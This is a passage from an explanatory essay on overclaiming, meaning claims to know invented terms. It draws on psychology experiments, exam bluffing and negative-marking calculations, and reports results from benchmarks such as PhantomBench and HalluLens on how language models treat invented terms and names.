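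Koriat and Levy-Sadot tested this observation in an experiment with 72 questions and 40 students. Each question named either something familiar, such as the ballet *Swan Lake*, or something obscure, such as the ballet *The Legend of Joseph*. It asked for a member of either a large category (the ballet's composer) or a small one (its choreographer). Familiar names raised the average feeling of knowing from 33.0 to 49.2. Larger categories also raised it, mainly when the name was familiar. A larger category brings more candidates to mind, even though having more answers to choose between ought to make a person less sure. Koriat and Levy-Sadot conclude that familiarity starts the search and that the results of the search then add to the feeling.

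Children learning words also have to judge what they know, and Hartin and colleagues discuss how a child might decide whether they know a word such as "zav". The child can sensibly claim to know a word if it feels very familiar or if a meaning comes readily to mind. This works for most words, but a person who knows a field well enough to produce a plausible meaning for any term in it will sometimes produce one for a term that doesn't exist.

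### Errors about the past

Someone who claims that an item is familiar is also claiming to have come across it before. A word can be easy to read because the reader has seen it many times, because it resembles other words, or because it appeared a moment ago. Koriat cites work by Jacoby and colleagues showing that people who can't identify the source of this ease may mistake it for a memory.

Hindsight bias involves a similar mistake. In a typical experiment, people estimate a quantity, learn the true figure, and then try to recall their estimate. Their recollections tend to shift towards the true figure. Someone who has forgotten the estimate has to reconstruct it with the true figure in mind. In *Overclaiming shares processes with the hindsight bias* (2018), Müller and Moshagen reported that the two errors are correlated across people, and they interpret both as products of memory. On this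 account, a respondent reads the foil, forms some idea of what it might mean, and then can't tell that they have only just formed it.

The correlation between overclaiming and hindsight bias could have causes other than memory. Someone who likes to appear knowledgeable might claim to know things that do not exist and also insist on having known an answer all along. But together with the experiments on feelings of knowing, the correlation makes it plausible that memory explains overclaiming in people who have no audience to impress.

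### Feeling like an expert

People also draw on their opinion of themselves. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, propose that people who are unsure whether they know a financial term judge by whether they are the sort of person who would. In one of their studies, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 terms. Twelve, such as "home equity", were real, and three were invented: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". Those who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, whatever their actual knowledge. In a further study, people overclaimed most in the fields, such as biology, where they rated themselves highly, a pattern that a general habit of boasting would not produce.

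Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning then tested whether people were protecting their reputations. They warned some participants that the list contained invented terms such as "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual". Overclaiming fell overall, as it did among the students whom Paulhus and colleagues warned. But self-rated experts still claimed to know more of the invented terms than other people did, as Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think* also reports. The researchers conclude that the link between self-rated expertise and overclaiming doesn't come from a wish to impress. This conclusion has the same weakness as the one about narcissists, since self-rated experts might bluff more than others with or without a warning. The warned group was also small, at 49 people according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*,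 so it is hard to rule out a modest change in the link.

Their last study is more convincing because it changed how much people thought they knew while barely changing what they knew. They randomly assigned participants to an easy quiz on well-known American places, a difficult quiz on very obscure ones, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz thought they knew more about geography, and they claimed more knowledge of nonexistent places, such as Cashmere, Oregon, than either of the other groups did. (There is a real Cashmere in the neighbouring state of Washington, so some participants may have recognised the name.) Answering a few easy questions gives people a new reason to think they know the subject but little new reason to bluff.

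Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning argue that people infer what they know partly from what they believe they ought to know. Much like Koriat, they reject the idea of a directory in memory. They write, in a passage quoted in Mental Floss' *Study Finds Experts Overestimate Their Knowledge*, that people "do not simply consult a 'mental index'" of what they know.

If that is right, the other items on a questionnaire should matter too, because a respondent who recognises them will feel knowledgeable. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning tested this in seven studies published in the management journal OBHDP in 2025. They placed invented finance terms, such as "reversed index", among either well-known terms, such as "bond" and "debt", or obscure ones, such as "hurdle rate" and "realized volatility". People claimed to know more of the invented terms when the real terms were well known. Atir and colleagues concluded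 that people recognised the real terms, decided that they knew the topic, and inferred that they knew the invented terms too.

This result may seem surprising, since an odd term stands out more among ordinary ones. It also complicates the scoring of overclaiming, because the same person, with the same knowledge and the same wish to impress, will get a higher bias score on an easier list. If feeling like an expert makes everything in the field seem more familiar, the low thresholds that earlier researchers linked to self-enhancement could come partly from a sincere inference about oneself.

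### Does knowing more help?

Atir and colleagues had measured whether people felt like experts, so these studies don't show that real experts overclaim the most. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, pooled 17 of their own studies to separate feeling like an expert from being one. People who knew more about a topic claimed less knowledge of its invented terms, and this protection was strongest among those who also considered themselves experts. Comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology pointed the same way, as did an experiment that manipulated expertise. The researchers call the protection modest.

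Atir and colleagues also found that knowledgeable people make these judgements more automatically, and that this goes with less false familiarity. Less knowledgeable people are more likely to deliberate, and Atir and colleagues suggest that deliberating may make a foil seem familiar. On Koriat's account, this is because the longer a person considers what "annualized credit" could mean, the more associations come to mind, and each one can feel like evidence. If so, telling people to think harder before they answer could increase false familiarity.

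Knowledge doesn't protect against every false memory, though. Neuroscience News' *Are You Sure?* describes a survey by Greene and colleagues in which people who knew more about a topic were almost twice as likely to remember events in that topic that had never happened. Experts may find it easier to rule out invented terms than invented events. A doctor who has never seen a supposedly basic medical term has good reason to doubt it, because it should have come up by now. But people who follow the news closely have forgotten many real events, so they have little reason to doubt a plausible invented one just because they don't remember it clearly.

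Studying a subject does not always teach people where their understanding stops. In *The Curse of Expertise*, people overrated their ability to explain topics related to their college major, and discovered this only when they had to write full explanations. Those with more education judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but still overrated themselves in the field they had studied.

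### What a first course does

An introductory course gives students real knowledge, which should reduce overclaiming, but it also makes them feel more expert, which should increase it. *Learning More Than You Can Know* (Atir and Dunning, 2025) measured which effect is larger by having students rate real and invented terms before and after either an introductory finance course or a course on another subject. Claimed knowledge of the invented finance terms rose by 56% among the finance students and by 8% in the comparison class, according to INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025).

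The finance students also became more confident that they could answer questions about the invented terms when a reward was at stake. A bluffer would have had reason to hold back in that case, so the students seem to have believed they knew the terms.

A second comparison, with a course on psychology and law, gave the same result, and the students' overclaiming was still elevated two years later. Students choose their courses, so those who take finance may differ from others in ways that a measurement at the start can't fully capture. Atir and Dunning therefore also ran two online experiments. Participants imagined working as consultants and received, at random, a short introduction to either GPS or another topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the lesson had not covered, even after the researchers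 accounted for their test performance.

Atir and Dunning found evidence for two mechanisms. Students who learn the basics begin to see themselves as experts and assume that they know whatever sounds related, much like the people who took the easy geography quiz. They also acquire a framework, or schema, into which new terms seem to fit. A student who has learned what dividends and yields are can quickly work out a plausible meaning for "rule of dividend yield", even though no such rule exists. A complete beginner wouldn't know enough to do this.

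The 2024 and 2025 findings are compatible if these gains come at different speeds. A first course quickly gives students vocabulary and confidence, but learning to notice that a supposedly standard term is missing from everything they have read probably takes much longer. Atir and Dunning did not follow students all the way to expertise, so it is still unclear when knowledge begins to outweigh the illusion. The same question applies to language models that developers specialise in one field or train further on new facts.

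### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they had done compared with others. The lowest-scoring quarter were on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that these students lacked the skill they needed both to do well and to recognise their mistakes. For example, a person needs to know the rules of grammar to write a correct sentence and to see that a sentence is wrong. Dunning later said that such people are not usually hesitant, because they have "something that feels to them like knowledge" (quoted by The NESS, 2015).

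Critics replied that much of the pattern would appear even if poor performers were no worse than others at judging themselves. The bottom quarter of a group must average about the 12th percentile, and the top quarter about the 88th. If nobody knows how they did and everyone guesses, somewhat optimistically, around the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter will overestimate themselves by 50 points and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by 26. Krueger and Mueller (2002) argued along these lines, combining a general belief that one is above average with regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores on one measure to be less extreme on another. Test scores also depend partly on luck, and the people at the bottom have had more than their share of bad luck.

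Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for signs of the effect that this artefact could not create. If people with low ability are especially poor judges of themselves, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the truth, and the relationship between ability and self-estimate should curve at the lower end. They tested 929 people who had first estimated their own intelligence, and found no significant evidence of either. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), however, collected much larger samples on grammar and logic and compared mathematical models of how people judge their answers. In the best-fitting models, poor performers are worse at telling which of their answers are right. So the familiar graph exaggerates the effect, but the effect seems to be partly real on at least some tasks.

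The artefact also explains away less than it may appear to. In the example above, poor performers are no worse at judging themselves than anyone else, but only because everyone judges themselves very badly. Overclaiming is easier to interpret. "Meta-toxins" do not exist, so we can tell that a claim to know them is false without comparing a noisy self-estimate with a noisy score.

The result of Kruger and Dunning's training experiment is harder to attribute to a statistical artifact, because students were assigned to the training at random. Students took a ten-item logic test and estimated how many problems they had answered correctly. Some then took a short lesson on solving such problems while the others did an unrelated task, and all of them reviewed their own tests. The lowest-scoring students had averaged fewer than one correct answer, and those who received the lesson lowered their estimate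 from about five to about one. These students still placed their general logical ability at around the 44th percentile, although Gizmodo wrote that the training made the effect "disappear".

So a short lesson in logic made people more modest, while a semester of finance made them less modest. The logic students learned a procedure and immediately used it to check answers they had already given, which showed them their mistakes. The finance students learned what many terms mean, but those definitions gave them no way to test whether an unfamiliar term was real.

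## What do students do in an exam when they do not know the answer?

A student in an exam has a stronger reason to bluff than someone filling in an anonymous questionnaire, because writing something may earn marks and a blank usually earns none. By 1950, American professors had asked students about things that did not exist to see how far they would go.

Samuel Fernberger, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, made up the word "psychoterminality" and asked 29 students to define it in their final exam. Two wrote that they did not know the term, and six left the question blank. The other 21 wrote between half a page and three pages each, explaining it as automatism, vitalism, hypnosis or the behaviour of lower animals. Museum of Hoaxes' *Bluffing on Exams* (2007) quotes and summarises the June 1950 New York Times article that reported this.

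The newspaper also described a larger study by Ernst Thelin and Paul Scott at the University of Cincinnati. They gave 147 students a test with many trick questions, such as who wrote a nonexistent book or what a made-up word meant. Every student bluffed, at rates from 5% to 81%. Men averaged 45.8% and women 43.4%. Freshmen bluffed most and seniors least.

Thelin and Scott defined bluffing as "pretending to have greater knowledge than is actually possessed", but some students may have sincerely thought they remembered the book. The difference between freshmen and seniors is also hard to interpret. Seniors may be more honest, or they may know enough to notice that a title is wrong, like the knowledgeable people who claimed to know fewer invented terms in the studies by Atir and colleagues. Some of the worst bluffers may also have left college before their senior year.

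In an exam, a student who doesn't remember psychoterminality will probably conclude that they missed a lecture, and may try to work out the meaning from the parts of the word. One reader of Museum of Hoaxes recalled a film exam that asked what a Sacher torte was. The reader didn't know, but correctly wrote that, judging by the word "torte", it was probably a kind of pastry. The same reasoning would fail for psychoterminality only because the professor invented the word.

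Other readers objected that students would be silly not to try when they lose nothing by a wrong answer. The Harvard Crimson (1924) made a similar complaint when it traced bluffing in college to early schooling, where teachers insist on a prompt answer of any sort and penalize a wrong answer no more than no answer. Critics say much the same about language model benchmarks.

The site's curator replied that ticking boxes at random would be guessing, but that these students had invented answers they must have known were wrong. The curator overstates this, since a student could half believe that psychoterminality had something to do with hypnosis, but is right that guessing differs from bluffing. The student who was asked about the Sacher torte admitted to guessing, while someone who fills three pages with a solemn account of psychoterminality hides any doubt. Both are trying for the mark. Having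 nothing to lose explains why students answer, but not why they hide their doubts, unless graders give higher marks to answers that sound sure.

### Do graders reward bluffing?

*Examsmanship and the Liberal Arts*, an essay Perry wrote in 1963 while advising students at Harvard, describes the best-known case of a successful bluff. A mathematics student, whom Perry calls Metzger, wandered into a social science test with a friend and took it under an absent student's name. He wrote about Geoffrey Gorer's *The American People*, which he had not read. He guessed from the name Geoffrey that Gorer came from an English-speaking culture. The other option was a book by Margaret Mead, whom he knew was an anthropologist, so he guessed that Gorer was one too. He then discussed how hard it is for anthropologists to be objective about a culture so close to their own.

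Metzger's essay received an A−, and the grader complained only that the observations could have been more precise. Metzger's friend, who had taken the course, got a C+. Metzger got a D on the test's short factual questions, where general reasoning helped little.

Perry calls this kind of writing "bull", which he defines as "relevancies, however relevant, without data". He calls its opposite "cow", a list of facts with no sense of what they mean or where they come from. According to Perry, instructors fail bull when they detect it but tend to give it high grades when they don't, and they usually give cow a C. He defends Metzger's grade as fair compared with the C's, because understanding how observers' backgrounds affect what they see is a form of knowledge. That may be true, but Metzger also gave the impression that he had read the book, which was a bluff even if everything he wrote about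 anthropology was sound.

Perry also describes an exercise in which Harvard had all its new students grade two history essays. The first was full of dates. The second had hardly any and was easy to mistake for bull, though Perry considered it good. The faculty's official grades were C+ and B+, and each year a larger majority of the students agreed with them. So graders at Harvard preferred interpretation to bare facts, but because neither essay was a bluff, the exercise couldn't show how often a bluff fooled them.

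Metzger was safe partly because he wrote in generalities, which a grader can't easily check. Some students recommended this. Carswell (1950), in a guide to beating Harvard's exams, advised students to open with a sweeping assumption and then discuss whatever they liked. Carswell argued that even if the grader rejected the assumption, the student would get a fair amount of credit for a discussion full of irrelevant facts.

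In The Harvard Crimson's *The Grader Replies*, an anonymous grader answered the guide, warning that vague generalities earn C's. To get an A, the grader said, students should include facts of any kind, such as the titles of six poems in a row, even if they weren't especially relevant. The letter is partly a joke, but the grader did have 92 exam books to read that week. Someone reading that quickly will notice whether an answer is specific but has little time to check whether the details are true.

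Sometimes marking rules excuse false details. When the SAT added a 25-minute essay in 2005, its official guide told scorers that writers could make factual errors, such as saying that the American Revolution began in 1842, that did not affect the quality of their essays. *New SAT*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes a sample essay that received the top score although it said two shots were fired at Fort Sumter in late 1862. About 4,000 were fired, in early 1861. Longer essays also consistently scored higher. The rule made some sense because the SAT was testing writing and not history, but it meant a student could safely invent a detail to fill out a paragraph.

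An experiment by Turpin and colleagues suggests that good bluffs impress readers even when they have no pile of exams to get through. The researchers asked people to explain various terms as convincingly as they could. Anyone who didn't know a term was told to make something up and not to worry about the truth (PsyPost, 2021). Other people then rated the explanations. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence* (2021), readers judged people who wrote more satisfying explanations to be more intelligent. They were right to some extent, because the ability to produce such explanations was correlated with intelligence. But these readers were not graders marking answers against a syllabus.

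None of this evidence shows how often a bluff earns marks. But if a blank earns nothing, a bluff only has to succeed occasionally to be worth trying.

### When is an answer worth giving?

A short calculation shows how the marking scheme affects whether a student should answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its average score is

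p − λ(1 − p)

Answering is better than leaving a blank when this is greater than zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + λ) > λ, so the student should answer when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

Suppose a student thinks an answer has a 40% chance of being right. With no penalty for errors, answering earns 0.4 points on average. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the average is 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4 points, so the student should leave the question blank.

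| Penalty for an error, λ | Answer if p is above | Average score when p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | +0.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.4 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −5.6 |

When λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 0, any answer that might be right is better than a blank. An examiner can set λ = t/(1 − t) to encourage students to answer only when their chance of being right is above a threshold t. For a threshold of 90%, for example, an error should lose the student 9 points.

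Many multiple-choice exams use a much milder penalty of 1/(k − 1) points, where k is the number of options. This is called formula scoring, a form of negative marking. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so its average score is 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.

With this penalty, a student who guesses blindly neither gains nor loses points on average, but one who can rule out one of the four options and guesses among the other three gains an average of a ninth of a point. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) therefore argued that a rational student never lowers their expected score by answering. Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013) tested that advice in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, in experiments described below.

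When students have to write the answer themselves, a wild guess is almost never right, so with even a small penalty for errors, guessing lowers their score on average. No definition of psychoterminality can be right. But students can only go by their own estimate of their chances. Someone who sincerely thinks they have a 60% chance of defining the word correctly will answer even if an error loses them a full point.

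A student's marks in an essay exam depend on the chance that the grader will accept the answer, which may be higher than the chance that it is right. Metzger could still have come out ahead under a heavy penalty for false claims, because his grader didn't notice the bluff. Negative marking discourages bluffing only to the extent that graders can recognise a wrong answer.

### What students do when errors cost marks

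In the first round of Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, students had to answer every question. Those who had to produce their own answers gave about three in ten of those answers a zero chance of being right. So students readily give answers they don't believe when the rules require it, and they will admit this if given a way to. Fernberger's students might also have admitted it if he had asked how sure they were.

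In that round, 46.7% of students' answers were right. When they could skip questions and lost one shekel per error, 76.4% of the answers they gave were right. But they answered only 38.0% of all the questions correctly, because some of the answers they withheld were right. Koriat and Goldsmith describe this as gaining accuracy at the expense of quantity.

The tenfold penalty made students more accurate still, but they lost more correct answers relative to the gain in accuracy. The students who faced it happened to know somewhat more already. After adjusting for this, and averaging over students who produced answers and those who chose from a list, the harsher penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 44.6% to 39.1%.

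This happens because students drop their worst answers first. Koriat and Goldsmith illustrate it with an imaginary person whose confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly over eleven levels, from 0 to 100%. If this person answers everything, half the answers are right. If they answer only when they are at least 50% confident, accuracy rises to 75%, and they still answer 41% of all questions correctly. If they raise the threshold to 90%, accuracy reaches 95%, but they answer only 17% of all questions correctly. Most of the additional answers they withhold at the higher threshold would have been right.

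In an earlier experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith took away all of a student's winnings for a single wrong answer. A quarter of the students made no errors. This rule raised accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with a milder penalty, but reduced the share of questions answered correctly by 13 points. Letting students skip questions under the milder penalty had raised accuracy by 19 points and reduced the share answered correctly by only 3.

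Students in the later experiment followed something close to the rule derived above. For each student, Koriat and Goldsmith found the confidence threshold that best explained which answers the student gave and which they withheld. These thresholds accounted for 92% of the decisions, but they weren't always the most profitable ones. Under the milder penalty, students who chose from five options typically required a confidence of 0.71, well above the break-even point. Under the tenfold penalty, the thresholds were a little too low on average, perhaps because the researchers had promised that nobody who ended with a loss would have to pay. Students who had to produce their own answers under this penalty averaged about 23 right answers and two or three wrong ones, so they roughly broke even.

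### Leaving too many blanks

To find out whether students skip the right number of questions, researchers need to know how they would have answered the ones they skipped. Philip Higham first tested this by asking students to go back and guess the answers they had left out. Later, he had students answer every question and put each answer in one of two columns, "go for points" or "guess". Only answers in the first column could gain or lose marks. The two methods gave similar results.

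In *No Special K!*, Higham used SAT questions with a penalty of either 0.25 or 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering broke even at a 20% or 80% chance of being right. He treated a score under such rules as depending on how many answers are right, how well the student can tell the right ones from the wrong ones (d′), and how readily the student submits an answer. On this analysis, formula scoring, which is meant to measure knowledge more purely by removing the effect of guessing, also reflects the student's judgement and caution.

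Arnold and colleagues give an example of how much this can matter. On a test with two options per question and a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, a student who gets half the answers right will score zero by submitting them all. With a d′ of 1.25, the same student could score 0.23 points per question by holding back the less certain half. A student who gets 85% right has much less to gain, since the best strategy is to hold back about 5% of the answers, which raises the score only from 0.70 to 0.72.

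Students tend to withhold too many answers. Higham and Arnold studied three formula-scored exams in an introductory psychology course and found that students omitted 25% of their answers when they should have omitted about 10%. They came no closer to the best rate by the third exam, despite seeing their earlier results. The scoring could explain a little of this caution, because a right answer in the "guess" column earned a bonus of a quarter of a point. On the later exams, which had four options per question and a penalty of about a third of a point for a wrong answer, the bonus meant that students needed about a 31% chance of being right, rather than 25%, to break even by answering.

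Arnold and colleagues then ran an experiment without the bonus. They gave 24 students three 26-question true/false tests, adding one point for each right answer and subtracting one for each error. Students omitted 32% of their answers, when 12% would have been best. After each test, the researchers told them how many answers they should have omitted and had them move answers between the columns to match, without changing any answers. On average, students moved about three right answers and two wrong ones into the "go for points" column. Their scores rose from 0.43 to 0.48 points per question.

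Following the advice never to omit an answer would have given them 0.45. This was no worse than relying on their own caution, but omitting a few answers was better. Omitting can help even though a blind guess on such a test doesn't lower the score on average, because a student who has learned something false will do worse than chance on some questions and can gain by omitting those answers if they seem doubtful. The advantage was less than one point on a 26-question test.

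Students may be too cautious because they notice errors more than missed opportunities. After the advice, they submitted 28 percentage points more of their wrong answers and 16 points more of their right ones. Their scores still rose because they had more right answers than wrong ones to begin with. In this experiment, students had to be told after every test how many answers it was best to omit, and they were just as cautious on the next one. In a later experiment with four-option questions, students who had received such feedback were more likely to omit the right number of answers on a further test without guidance.

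Excessive caution can make an exam unfair. Suppose two students can each narrow 12 four-option questions down to two options, on an exam with the usual penalty of a third of a point for each wrong answer. The student who answers all 12 will gain four points on average, while the one who dislikes risk and leaves them blank will gain none, although they know the same amount. If men are more willing than women to take such a risk, or one group of students more than another, the penalty will create a difference in scores that has nothing to do with knowledge. The small difference Thelin and Scott found between men and women is weak evidence on this question, because an answer to a trick question shows little about willingness to risk marks. Certainty-based marking, in which students state how sure they are of each answer, is one attempt to make scores depend less on such all-or-nothing gambles.

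### When the wrong answer feels right

Penalties work only if students have some idea which of their answers are wrong. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones like those in Koriat's 1995 study, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people think is Sydney. Thirty students answered the questions and rated their confidence. In a separate round, they could skip questions, and a wrong answer lost them as much as a right answer earned.

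On the ordinary questions, students' average confidence was 31%, and 28% of their answers were right. On the deceptive ones, their average confidence was 32%, but only 12% of their answers were right. Their confidence also predicted which answers were right much less well on the deceptive questions, where it explained only 3% of the variation in whether an answer was right, compared with about 64% on the ordinary ones.

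Students used their confidence to decide whether to answer both ordinary and deceptive questions. They required about 68% confidence for ordinary questions and about 63% for deceptive ones.

A heavier penalty for wrong answers wouldn't fix misplaced confidence. In Koriat and Goldsmith's simulation of a person whose confidence has no relation to accuracy, raising the threshold for answering reduced the number of right answers but left the share of given answers that were right at 50%. Negative marking can therefore discourage a student who knows they have never seen the word "psychoterminality" from writing three pages about it, but it does much less to deter one who is sure they remember it from a lecture.

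## How often do language models claim to know things that do not exist?

Fernberger tested 29 students with one invented word. Researchers can ask a language model about thousands of invented things, and about each one in several ways, because every conversation starts afresh and earlier questions can't reveal that the things are made up.

The early GPT model that passed the human questionnaire was GPT-3.5. Ann Speed of Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, typed in each item in 2023, hoping that the foils would reveal the model's tendency to give false information. *Assessing the nature of large language models* reports that Speed dropped the questionnaire after the model scored perfectly twice. These scores were weak evidence that GPT-3.5 could recognise the limits of its knowledge, because its training text may have included the published foils. Speed thought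 this was not a major concern, since many of the tests were hard to find.

### Sixty-two thousand foils

PhantomBench is in effect an overclaiming questionnaire for machines. Its 62,411 foils consist of 36,901 invented terms and 25,510 invented names. Jung and Gonen built them from 17 collections of real medical, scientific and legal terms and real names of events, works and places. Their program invents words by joining the beginning of one word to the end of another, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words in a real term with invented ones, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". It makes other terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", by recombining whole words. It makes names by adding a rare word to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner".

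Some random combinations turn out to be real, so Jung and Gonen searched for each candidate in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 of 109,573 that appeared at least once. They then removed some of the names that shared a pattern.

A foil that is absent from a collection may still exist. Jung and Gonen checked a sample of 2,260 foils with the help of Google Search, and 104 appeared to be real. Another check found that 156 had a close variant in Dolma, such as "vibration coefficients" for the foil "vibratory coefficients". Leaving out either group changed each model's error rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. Paulhus and colleagues kept the foils that helped to identify narcissists, but Jung and Gonen did not choose foils for how well they fooled models.

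Jung and Gonen asked four main kinds of question about each foil: whether it existed, what it meant, when it appeared or happened, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each answer was an abstention. Abstentions included saying "I don't know", doubting that the thing exists, asking for context and suggesting a similar name. An answer failed if it gave information about the foil as if it were real, without enough caveats. Four people also judged 120 answers, and Gemini agreed with them at least as often as they agreed with one another.

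### When the question assumes that the thing exists

Six small open models answered questions about the whole set. The table gives the percentage of answers in which they failed to abstain, averaged over the 17 collections.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
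| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| All six | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 25.1 |

The models differ about as widely as the students Thelin and Scott tested, whose rates of bluffing on trick questions ranged from 5% to 81%, though the two tests have little else in common. All six models did worse when asked what a foil meant than when asked whether it existed.

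A question about a date also assumes the thing exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B failed on 1.4% of these, compared with 10.0% when asked directly about existence. So the assumption built into the question can't be the whole explanation. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or place has to be specific, while many answers could serve as a meaning. A model can assemble a meaning for "entermolecule chemistry" from its parts, as a student could, but nothing in the name suggests a year. Consistent with this, questions about a term's origin, uses or relation to other terms also produced more failures than questions about dates and places.

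The low figures for dates may also understate how often the models confabulate. In a finer classification of the answers, Jung and Gonen counted a reply as an abstention if it declined to give a date but still treated the foil as real. Of 64 abstentions they read closely, 11 contained a false statement about something related.

The rise from 16.2% to 33.4% resembles the finding by Atir and colleagues that people claimed more knowledge of invented finance terms when the terms around them were well known. In both cases, something outside the foil makes it seem more real. But Atir and colleagues changed the neighbouring items and kept the question the same, whereas Jung and Gonen changed the question and therefore what counts as an error, from wrongly saying "yes" to making up a definition. Well-known neighbours also seem to work by making people feel knowledgeable, and there is no reason to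 think that a request for a definition does this to a model. A true counterpart would put the same foil among well-known or obscure terms and ask the model the same question each time.

Fernberger's exam is closer in form because it asked students to define the invented word. But he didn't ask another group whether the word existed, so we can't tell how much his wording affected their answers.

The models resembled people more closely in failing more often on foils that looked plausible. They were more likely to accept a foil if it closely resembled the real term or name it was based on, or if a language model assigned its wording a high probability. The correlations were only about 0.2, but they had the same sign in all seven models that Jung and Gonen compared. People seem to make a similar mistake when they recognise both words in "plates of parallax" and claim to know the term.

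### Larger, newer and specialised models

A more capable model isn't always more reliable on foils. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 2.8% of a sample of invented technical terms as real when asked whether they existed, but 35.0% when asked what they meant. For invented names of events, works and places, the rates were 29.3% and 28.6%. A failure of control could explain the gap for technical terms, but it is a poor explanation for the names, because asking directly whether they existed did not lower the rate.

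Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, showed some of the widest gaps. At its lowest level of reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, failed on 4.1% of the questions about whether a technical term existed and 54.8% of those about its meaning. The rates fell to 2.4% and 41.0% at the medium level, but this may not mean that more reasoning helps. At that level the model reached its length limit before finishing about a fifth of its answers about meaning and three quarters of those about place, and Jung and Gonen scored only the finished ones. The reasoning models also came from different developers than the models they were compared with, so the high rates could have causes other than reasoning.

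In the Qwen 3 family, the failure rate on the meaning of technical terms fell from 22.8% at 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable values set during training) to 8.0% at 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. Llama's rate nearly doubled, from 26.4% at 8 billion parameters to 50.9% at 70 billion, but the larger model also came from a later release.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the effect of size from that of release. It tested 13 models on two kinds of foil. The first was 8,000 invented names, such as "Penapis lusitanica", made by mixing words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. The second was 1,950 businesses, events and products invented by language models, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Averaged over the two kinds, Llama 3.1 70B treated 24.0% of the foils as real, while Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same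 size, accepted 40.8%. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the older release, accepted only 6.9%. Meta's changes between the releases therefore had a large effect, and size alone can't explain the result for Llama in PhantomBench.

All 13 models accepted the names mixed from real ones more often than the invented businesses, events and products. For GPT-4o, the rates were 65.9% and 18.7%. The parts of a Latin species name may give a model more clues about what the name could refer to, but the difference in subject matter may also contribute to the gap. A Claude model described the invented "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could confidently say.

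Specialised training had mixed effects in PhantomBench. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma, accepted 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral accepted 76%, compared with 67% for the general Mistral model, and SaulLM, a legal version of Mistral, accepted 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model. The two Mistral results resemble the finding that students claimed to know more invented finance terms after a finance course, but the MedGemma result is the opposite. The extra training may instead have made the two Mistral versions less likely to decline, without making the invented terms seem more familiar.

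### Caution or knowledge?

To separate a model's criterion from its discrimination, we need to know both its failure rate on foils and how often it answers questions about real things. Bang and colleagues measured the latter with 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951.

In the table, attempting one of these questions counts as a hit and accepting a foil counts as a false alarm. d′ and c are calculated here from the rates Bang and colleagues report, using the same formulas as for the human questionnaire.

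| Model | Attempts real questions | Accepts foils | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.9% | 13.2% | 0.16 | +1.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.2% | 86.4% | 0.32 | −1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43.2% | 6.9% | 1.31 | +0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 95.9% | 42.3% | 1.93 | −0.77 |

Comparing the models on foils alone makes Llama 3.1 8B look much more reliable than GPT-4o, because it leaves out the 83% of real questions that Llama also declined. By this estimate, Llama could hardly tell the two sets apart. Mistral 7B was almost as poor at telling them apart but answered nearly everything. GPT-4o was the best of the four at telling them apart, and it accepted many foils because its threshold for answering was low.

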